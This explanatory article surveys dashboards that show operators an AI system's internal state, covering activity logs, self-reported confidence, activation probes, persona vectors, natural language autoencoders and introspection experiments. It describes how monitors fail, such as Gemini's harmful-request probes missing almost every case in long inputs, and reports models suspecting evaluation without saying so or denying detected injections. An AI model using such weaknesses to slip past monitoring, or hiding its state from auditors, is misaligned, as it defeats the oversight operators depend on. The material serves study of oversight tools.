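# Dashboards of an AI system's internal state: what they show operators, how they mislead, and what makes them trustworthy

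## What is a dashboard of an AI system's internal state?

A dashboard of an AI system's internal state shows a person part of what is happening inside the system, as text, numbers, colours or charts. The internal state is whatever inside the system shapes its next action: its settings, its record of the conversation so far, its plans, the reasoning text it produces before answering, and the numbers its neural network computes along the way. Simple dashboards come with many AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a search engine. Research groups have built more ambitious dashboards that show, for example, how old a chatbot seems to assume its user is.

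Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a faulty login. The agent edits files in the main window, and a panel beside it shows the current step ("adding the refresh call"), the effort setting ("high"), memory use (25%), cost so far ($0.84) and a green confidence bar. No product has exactly this panel, but the first four items exist in some form in Anthropic's Claude products, and the last in Devin, Cognition's coding agent. The five items have little in common, though they look like similar gauges on screen and the differences become clear only after some digging in the vendors' documentation.

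Memory use is the most straightforward measure. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. In Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, the memory bar shows how much of the window the input tokens filled as of the model's latest response, excluding output tokens. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and the input was 50,000, the bar shows 25%. The bar doesn't change until the next response, even if the programmer pastes in more text. Another Claude Code command adds an estimate for newer messages, so it can show a higher figure.

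The cost is a running total of the estimated cost of each call to the model. If a company has set a spending limit, Claude Code can show both the percentage of the limit used and the dollars spent. The percentage updates with every response, but the dollar figure updates only about every five minutes, so two figures on the same line may briefly not match.

The effort item repeats the setting someone chose and doesn't measure anything. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to how Claude models reason before they answer, describes effort as soft guidance, and on a simple request the model may skip the preliminary reasoning. The dashboard would therefore still show "High" if the agent were doing very little.

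The software around the model can show the current step in two ways. It can print the name of the tool the agent is calling, which is a fact about the program, or it can print a sentence the model wrote. Some Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls, and each update arrives before the call it introduces. In that case, "adding the refresh call" describes an edit that has not happened yet.

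In *Devin 2.1* (2025), Cognition announced that Devin would rate its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. The company reported that green ratings were twice as likely as red ones to lead to a merged pull request (a proposed code change that the project accepts). It did not explain how Devin chooses the colour. The ratio also doesn't show how often a green rating precedes success, since success rates of 80% and 40% would produce it, but so would 10% and 5%, in which case most green ratings would precede a failure. The rating also affects what Devin does, because Devin waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead.

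### Some terms

The programmer's employer is the operator, the person or organisation that runs an AI system and is responsible for what it does. Anthropic and Cognition are vendors, which make the AI system or the product around it, and usually the display too. The end user is the person who types to the system and gets its answers. A freelance programmer would be both operator and end user, but when a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the operator and its customers are the end users.

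A reading is one value on a dashboard, and it must come from a defined measurement. The memory percentage clearly qualifies, but the effort label is a borderline case.

Most of the state in the programmer's panel is stored in ordinary software around the language model, where an engineer can look it up. The model itself is harder to inspect. It is a neural network that passes tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations contain the information the network has computed about the text so far, including information that never appears in its output, but they are unlabeled.

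### Where readings come from

*Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, sorts the field by what people might want to see of an agent (such as its goals, beliefs, plans, memory and tool use) and by who wants to see it. Sorting readings by their source is more useful for judging whether to believe a display, because each source is prone to different errors.

Activity records are the most common source. The software around the model keeps an activity log, a time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls, inputs and results, and the dashboard counts and times the entries. Sentry's *AI Agents Dashboards* describes a typical product, which charts agent runs, response times, tokens, tool calls, tool errors and estimated cost, and lets an engineer open a trace of each run step by step. An open standard, OpenTelemetry, sets a common format for the entries, so that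 one company's dashboard can read another's log. These readings are about as reliable as any on an AI dashboard, but they don't show whether the agent made the right choices. In an example from Sentry's developer guide *AI agent observability*, conventional monitoring shows a request that succeeded in 4.2 seconds. The agent made five model calls during that request, and the third picked the wrong tool. The tool returned outdated information, which the model summarised accurately. A full trace would include the wrong tool call, but someone would still have to recognise the mistake.

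The model's own words are a second source. They include self-reports, which are a model's answers to questions about its state, and displayed reasoning, which is intermediate text shown before or beside the answer. Displayed reasoning may differ from what the model produced. Anthropic, for example, returns a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. Newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Devin's colours may also be self-reports, since Cognition describes the agent as expressing its confidence, but a separate program could be calculating them.

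Some dashboards measure the model's activations instead of relying on what it says. Chen, Wu and colleagues built the best-known prototype, TalkTuner, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Next to an ordinary chat window, it shows the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the chatbot appears to assume for its user, each with a percentage. All four start as "unknown" and change during the conversation. The values come from probes, which are small classifiers each trained to predict one property from the activations. In this model, the activations are 5,120 numbers per token at every layer. Two later prototypes use related methods to show the chatbot's own personality traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) shows the predicted traits to the person designing the chatbot, before anyone else talks to it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over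 Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a wheel of trait scores that changes during the chat, with a history panel that takes the user back to the message that caused a shift.

All three are research prototypes. Outsiders build them on open models because they need the activations, which a company selling access to a closed model does not normally provide. Chen and colleagues used Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B for this reason. For most commercial systems, only the vendor could supply these readings.

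A dashboard item can have a name and a place on the screen before it has a source of data. AICO is an open-source project to build an agent with an avatar, hobbies and moods. Boeni Industries' *Agency Metrics & State Visibility* lists the values that AICO's users might see. A few already work, such as a curiosity level and the agent's "primary focus", which is whichever of its intentions scores highest at that moment. Others, including the agent's current emotional state and the strength of its relationship with the user, are planned for the user interface but are not yet finished as metrics. To their credit, the developers label these as work in progress.

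### The 2023 proposal

TalkTuner grew out of an incident with ChatGPT. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, recounts how the Harvard computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked the chatbot in Portuguese in 2023 what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine forms, which revealed an assumption about her gender that English would have hidden. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms.

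*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) argues that chatbots should have instruments that run alongside the conversation, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. It suggests showing two things in almost every case. The first is the system's model of its user, including age, sex, country and perhaps a judgement of the user's conduct. A 53-year-old in London, for example, would want to know if the chatbot's advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. The second is the system's model of itself, such as whether it is currently producing fiction or fact.

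The proposal assumes that neural networks contain models of the world that people can find and interpret, an assumption Viégas and Wattenberg called controversial. On the opposing view, a language model is a haphazard collection of statistics, and there may be nothing coherent to display. Viégas and Wattenberg answered that partial models would be enough, because a dashboard needs only a few quantities that affect behaviour. They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either a system model or a user model in any large system. A year later, Chen and colleagues found some evidence, but only for the user model and only in one chatbot.

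### Who gets to see it

Some displays serve a single operator. GitLab, whose platform many companies use to store and manage code, released one in beta in 2026. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes a page that shows a company which agents ran, who started them, which projects they touched and how many tool calls they made. The company can also download an unalterable copy of a session as evidence for an auditor. Only people with owner-level access or a special role can open the page. Other displays, such as Devin's colours, go to all of a vendor's customers in the same form. The vendor chooses what appears, but each customer can at least compare the reading with the outcome, for example by counting how many green lights led to usable code.

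A member of the public has no such history and no access to the log, so they depend entirely on what is published with the number: a definition of what was measured, a date, and evidence that an outsider can check. Amplifying (2026), a website that tracks coding agents, provides some of this. It publishes its method, dated figures such as a count of about 161,000 pull requests for Devin, and a notice that the count excludes private company projects. But these figures cover only the agent's public activity. They don't show its internal state, which an outsider cannot observe without help from the operator or vendor.

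If AI systems came with common instruments whose readings were public, people could also begin to argue about which readings are acceptable. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, compare this to the speedometer. Because every car has one, a society can set speed limits and drivers can obey them. Without common instruments for AI, they think, it is hard even to form a view about what is acceptable. The analogy holds only if the instruments mean the same thing in every system, and no two vendors' confidence indicators are known to mean the same thing.

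### Explanation or performance

In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg brought TalkTuner to a workshop they led with the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Technologists, researchers and practitioners discussed what such a display would mean for policy, and where its risks, such as reinforcing bias or helping people misuse a system, might outweigh the benefits of openness. One question from the workshop was "how can we tell the difference between explanation and performance?" According to Weaver, some participants objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, or that a simplified interface can obscure what it is supposed to clarify. They proposed giving users access to the traits that a system infers about them.

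We can start to define a dashboard of an AI system's internal state by asking whether its readings change when the system's state changes, and whether it would show bad news. A display that passes both tests can be crude and still be honest in the sense that matters to an operator. If its makers chose and styled it to reassure, it is marketing, even if every number on it is correct. The touchscreen in a Tesla, for example, shows the cars that the vehicle has detected around it. Viégas and Wattenberg noticed that at traffic lights these cars sometimes flicker and jump between lanes on the screen. A designer could have smoothed that away, but leaving it in reminds the driver that the system does not model its surroundings perfectly.

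The items on the programmer's panel differ in how well they report the system's state. The memory bar rises as the session fills up, and in one of Anthropic's sample designs it turns red at 90%. The effort label changes only when somebody changes the setting, which is fine as long as nobody reads it as a measure of diligence. Devin's rating can be negative, and Cognition advises customers that a red task is best given to a human engineer. It is less clear whether the rating follows the agent's state, though the merge figures suggest that it isn't arbitrary. Linear, whose project-tracking software can pass tasks to Devin, advertises the same colours as a sign of the agent's "self-awareness", but a correlation with merged code cannot support that claim. AICO's relationship score is open to doubt because the plan is to show it only where it suits the user experience.

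A display's appearance doesn't show whether it reports a system's internal state. The status bar in Claude Code displays whatever a script prints, so it would show "focus: 98%" even if the script measured nothing. Anthropic suggests testing a new script with an invented value, such as 25% memory use, and the resulting bar looks exactly like one from a real session.

Designers don't always leave readings out to help sell a product. Viégas and Wattenberg imagined a coding assistant that estimates its user's skill, and suggested that designers ask whether such a reading is true, necessary and kind. Kindness is a decent reason to leave a low score off the screen, but doing so also withholds bad news, and the person looking at the dashboard can't tell why it is missing.

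## How is a reading taken from inside a model?

A reading from inside a model starts with numbers inside the network called activations. No single activation represents the user's age, for example, and most help to represent many things at once, so somebody has to build a tool that turns them into a percentage, a score or a sentence. Researchers have used linear probes, which are small classifiers; persona scores, which measure how far the activations point in a chosen direction; and natural language autoencoders, which write a description. Whoever builds the tool chooses a layer, a token and a set of training examples, and those choices affect the reading.

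### Linear probes

TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype that shows what a chatbot assumes about its user, gets its percentages from linear probes, which learn from examples with known answers. Chen and colleagues could find no suitable collection of real conversations in which each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were known, so they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat, write 13,900 conversations. For each one, they specified an attribute, such as the user being male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

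The researchers then checked the labels by having GPT-4 classify the attribute from the text. Its answer matched the intended label in 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender conversations and 95% of the socioeconomic conversations. GPT-4 couldn't classify education reliably, so those labels went unchecked. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

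Next, the researchers added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, as if the chatbot had started to say it. They recorded the activations at the last token of this phrase, where the network is about to produce the answer. The probe multiplies each activation from one layer by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the total z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the weights until conversations with, say, adolescent users get high values and all others get low ones.

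Each category has its own probe, so age needs four (child, adolescent, adult and older adult). The probes' outputs need not add up to 100%, so a user could score high on both "male" and "female", or on neither. The screen shows only the top category for each attribute unless the user opens a menu. The percentage is the probe's confidence, based on the conversations it was trained on, and the chatbot does not compute it.

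Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the synthetic conversations and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. Then 19 people tried the system, asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, including the early ones when users had revealed little, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. There were only eight men and eleven women, so this gap might not hold up in a larger sample. It is less surprising that accuracy was lower than on the synthetic conversations, since a person planning a workout has no reason to hint at their education.

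*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports a more recent check on real users, using similar probes on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and its results are not very encouraging either. The probes beat both random guessing and always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. Gemma's education probe failed to do so on a dataset where users had picked their own topics, which should have made guessing easier.

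A bigger problem with the 94 to 98% is that the user's words also pass through the network, and a probe may simply pick up traces of them. The figures therefore don't establish that the chatbot has formed a picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short runs of characters or words from TalkTuner's conversations, without using any activations. The classifier reached 92 to 98%, and all of TalkTuner's published reading accuracies fell within its margin of error.

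Garg suggests judging any probe against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, Marks and Tegmark built probes in 2023 that separate true statements from false ones. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, which is chance. With the ceiling set at 1, the probes cover 94% of the gap between the wording-only score and the ceiling, so U is 0.94. For TalkTuner, the wording-only classifier already scores close to the ceiling, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence either way on whether LLaMa2Chat models its users. Chen and colleagues had argued that their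 probes detected more than wording because accuracy rose in deeper layers, but that argument now looks weaker. The wording-only classifier fell to between 76 and 90% when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, so a harder test might still show an advantage for the probes.

A probe that only picks up the wording of a conversation could still guess a user's age well, but anyone could make that guess from the transcript without examining the model's internal state.

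### Persona scores

A probe needs thousands of labelled conversations. *Neural Transparency*, the 2025 prototype that predicts a chatbot's personality from its instructions, uses a simpler method that doesn't require training a classifier. The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For empathy, they had Anthropic's Claude Haiku write five pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the chatbot to respond with compassion and the other with detachment. Claude Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. The chatbot responded to each situation under each of the ten instructions, producing 400 replies. Another model rated the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded compassionate replies that scored below 50 and detached replies that scored above it.

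They averaged the activations of the compassionate replies, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a persona vector, a direction that runs from detached to compassionate. To score a new chatbot, the system takes the activations a at the last token of its instructions and measures how far they extend along the persona vector b:

s = (a · b) / |b|

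Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The length of b is √(9 + 16) = 5, so s = 10/5 = 2. Doubling b to (6, 8) still gives 2, because only the direction of b affects the score. Activations of (−4, 3) would score 0, even though they are larger than a, because they lie at right angles to b. A negative score means that the instructions lean towards detachment.

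The person designing the chatbot sees a percentage instead of the raw score of 2. To calculate it, the researchers had Haiku write 50 prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They divide each chatbot's score by the most extreme score from those prompts in the same direction. If the highest score was 5, then 2 becomes 0.4, and the chart shows "empathetic" at 40% and "unempathetic" at zero. If the highest had been 2.5, the same chatbot would be shown as 80% empathetic. The percentage therefore measures how the chatbot's instructions compare with the most extreme ones Haiku happened to write, not how often the chatbot will be kind.

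The score also changes for reasons unrelated to personality. Shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, and prompts without full, properly punctuated sentences gave unstable results. The researchers suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise. That explanation is a little odd, because the score they define uses only the last token.

To validate the scores, they had Haiku write 25 prompts per trait that asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 5, then checked how closely the scores followed the levels. They report R², the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line fit to the levels. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. They used the same comparison to choose the layer, so these figures are probably slightly too high.

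The test compares the score with what the prompt asked for, but not with what the chatbot then did. This worries me here, as it does with most instruments of this kind.

This may matter little for empathy, since chatbots mostly follow such instructions. It matters more for hallucination, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to make things up, and a chatbot can do so even when its instructions never mention accuracy. The same gap affects the prototype's user study, in which people were counted as misjudging their own chatbots on 11 of 15 traits. The study treated the persona scores as correct, so some of the errors may be in the scores.

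### Natural language autoencoders

Probes and persona scores can only measure properties that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method without this limit. It trains two language models together. The verbalizer receives one activation (here, the full list of numbers for one token at one layer) and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then predicts the numbers from those paragraphs alone. If the prediction is close, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

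Both start as copies of the model under study. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the version that the reconstructor, AR, rebuilds from the text z:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team reports the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the reconstructor's error, L, by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the reconstructor's error is 0.15 and the error from guessing the average is 0.5, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

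This formula doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into gibberish while the score went up. The team therefore gives both models a warm start by training them on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

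A reader clicks on a token in a transcript to see its description. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the message. This led the team to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which the question was in English but the answer was still in another language.

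The descriptions also contain false details, which the team calls confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the passage supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes, 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, is less cautious and describes the method as one that "does speak for itself".

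The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The Alignment Forum post describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which researchers asked Claude for false guesses in the warm start. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a normal one, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal one, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The reconstructions were probably good partly because both versions still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which much of the reconstruction depends on.

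Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Directions to "the red house past the church" will get a visitor to the right door even if the house is orange. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one published autoencoder, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor picked the right description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim added, it picked the right one only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 pairs.

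Training can fix some of this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones near the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing so throughout training made them vague. They also found that long training made the descriptions worse at revealing some things, such as when a book was written, even while reconstruction kept improving.

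Auditors at Anthropic already use the method before a model's release, partly to find out whether the model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if at least one description mentioned being evaluated. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. The rate tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, so the reading seems to follow something in the model. But they warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. The method takes too much computation for most live displays for now, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

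### When conditions change

An instrument that works on its training examples can fail on other inputs without any visible sign. Google DeepMind had this problem with probes it built to flag requests for harmful help in Gemini, its main language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* on short inputs, but Gemini accepts inputs of around a million tokens.

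The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose 50 revealing tokens score 10 each, all the others score −1, and the alarm goes off above 0. In a request of 500 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the alarm goes off. If the same 50 tokens appear in a request of 500,000, the average is close to −1 and the alarm stays off. The table shows this effect in practice, with the miss rate (the share of harmful requests the probe passed as harmless) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it flagged).

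| How the probe combines token scores | Miss rate, short inputs | Miss rate, long inputs | False alarm rate, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

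Relying on the highest-scoring tokens catches everything, but it also flags almost half of ordinary long requests, probably because a few tokens in a million will score high by accident. Using short windows is a good compromise. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The plain average would be the worst choice for a dashboard that monitors an agent running all day, because the gauge could drift towards "fine" as the session grew, whatever the agent was doing.

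New data can differ from a probe's training data in more than length. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a test of probes for the intent behind a prompt, using 29 datasets and leaving each one out of training in turn. The best probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.998 on familiar data to 0.918 on unseen datasets, apparently because the probe had learned a mixture of intent and the quirks of its training data. Some probes still ranked cases well within each new dataset, but their scores were not comparable from one round of training to the next. A vendor that retrains a probe but keeps the old threshold for turning the light red could have the same problem.

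Confidence displays have a similar weakness. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct did worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on those tasks could still do well, so the information was still in the activations, but its relation to correctness had changed. Operators would therefore want to know whether a vendor has tested its confidence reading on tasks like theirs.

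### Does the model use what the reading shows?

Activations can contain information that has no effect on the answer. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers change the activations and watch the output. For each user attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. While LLaMa2Chat was answering, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers, to shift the model's representation of the user towards "female" in one run and "male" in another. They then asked GPT-4 to identify which answer came from which run, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

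GPT-4 was right for 80 to 93% of the questions, depending on the attribute, with the probes that produce TalkTuner's readings. It was right for 93 to 100% with a second set, trained on activations at the end of the user's message, although these probes were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. The effects could be hard to spot from a single answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

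This is better evidence for a user model than the accuracy figures, though pushing the model strongly along a direction shows only that the direction can change its answers. The model may rely on it less in ordinary use. Accuracy about the user is also an awkward measure of how well the dashboard reads the chatbot. One man in the study kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed that the chatbot took him for a woman. The reading correctly showed what the chatbot assumed, but it counts as an error in the 78% figure because the assumption was wrong.

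Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most endings became "mouse" or "house", but the team reports a success rate of only about half, and some of the lines were odd. *Neural Transparency* includes no test of this kind for its persona scores and leaves steering to future work.

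Operators often want to know whether the model would have acted differently in other circumstances, which is harder to determine. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B, another small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, and then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether a judge could tell from the autoencoder's description that the mark had misled the model. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder improved the results much, and they suspect that activations hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. To check whether the mark had misled the model, they removed it and ran the question again, which an operator can do without access to activations.

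## Can a model report its own state?

Most operators can't read a model's activations, but a dashboard can send the model a question such as "How focused are you, from 0 to 9?" and display the reply as a gauge. This works with any model and uses a few tokens.

But a language model produces this number the way it produces any other text, by choosing a likely next token. Its training data is full of people and fictional robots describing their moods, and vendors then train it further in how an assistant should talk about itself. Both can lead to a fluent answer unrelated to what the network is computing. An answer can even be true without any self-inspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, but only because it was trained to say so.

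Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, counts a model's report of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must also affect the report from inside the network, because a human reader could infer the state from the model's earlier answers just as the model could. Finally, the model must register the state before describing it. If somebody stimulates a network so that it is inclined to write "love", and it ends the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it has written the word without first recognising its state. An operator could do without this last criterion, but an inaccurate or ungrounded report is useless.

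### Numeric ratings

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether a model's ratings of itself correspond to anything inside it. They used eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Some conversations covered everyday tasks, and others covered topics likely to provoke a particular mood.

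The researchers studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They built a probe for each state in much the same way as a persona vector, from contrasting replies such as focused and distracted ones. After every reply, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. They kept the question and the rating out of the rest of the conversation, so one rating could not influence the next. To get finer values than whole digits, they averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. A model that puts 50% on 6 and 50% on 8 gets a rating of 7.

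They read the probe twice, first over the model's reply, before the question, and then at the token where the model was about to give its rating. An operator would want the rating to match the first reading, which reflects the model's state while it worked.

The ratings mostly did not track the earlier probe readings. Only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state showed a positive and statistically significant link between the two. In those 13, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, a correlation of about 0.14. With the later reading, 19 combinations showed a link and the probe explained 13.6%, a correlation of about 0.37. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for the same states fell, although the drift in focus disappeared when the researchers left out the first turn.

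Asking the model to rate itself also disturbed its state. Martorell and Bianchi compared probe readings at the token where the model was about to give its rating with readings at the same token in the original conversation, where the user's next ordinary message came instead. The readings differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a typical value to a level normally seen in about one case in a thousand. A neutral question about the length of the last reply caused an equally large shift, so the disturbance has little to do with feelings.

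The ratings partly depend on the model's activations. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating followed its own probe more closely than any of the other three in only 9 combinations. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the wellbeing rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for wellbeing. Focus ratings had more in common with the model's ratings of the user's focus than with its ratings of "the assistant", so a focus gauge built this way might partly show how focused the user seems.

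Some of the mismatch may come from the probes, which, like TalkTuner's, may only detect wording. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the digit, so the probe may be detecting the rating itself, in which case even 13.6% would be too high. Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes in two ways that didn't involve ratings. Steering a model along each probe's direction changed its tone as expected, according to a separate judge model, and replies written under an instruction such as "respond in the happiest way possible" nearly always scored higher. Whatever the probes measure, a rating that doesn't match the tone of the model's latest reply is a poor gauge.

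Larger models' ratings did not match the earlier reading any better. But the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, and none could reason before answering, so the result may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

### Injected concepts

A model's ratings of its own state are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead put a known state into the model and ask whether it detects it. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same kind of prompt with other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

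At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could reveal the word. Without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name, so the model's descriptions of how the thought felt may be embellishment.

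Success also depended on the warning. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, and just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Operators would ask a question more like this one, because they rarely know in advance what might go wrong inside a model.

Other teams have since found similar abilities in open models. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to pick the position or answer "none" (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, 2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how detection works inside Google's Gemma 3.

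| Source | Model | Task | Success with an injection | False claims without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Notice and name | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Notice; name | up to 53.9%; up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Notice; name | up to 31.7%; up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | Notice | 10.8% | 0% |
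| Zou and colleagues | Three models, 4 to 12 billion parameters | Pick the position | 44 to 66% (chance: 10%) | 11 to 37% |

These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers searched for layers and strengths that worked. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

Models detect a change more easily than they identify it. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, the wrong concept was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then make up its content. Injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with strange claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

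A model's self-reports depend heavily on how its vendor trained it to talk about itself. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma answers "no" by default, and a large enough disturbance in earlier layers suppresses that answer. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed the trained model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0 to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect from the prompt alone. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections in its answers while its activations showed clear signs of detecting them. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%,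 while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An update to the model or its instructions could therefore change how a self-report gauge behaves, even if nothing else about the model's state had changed.

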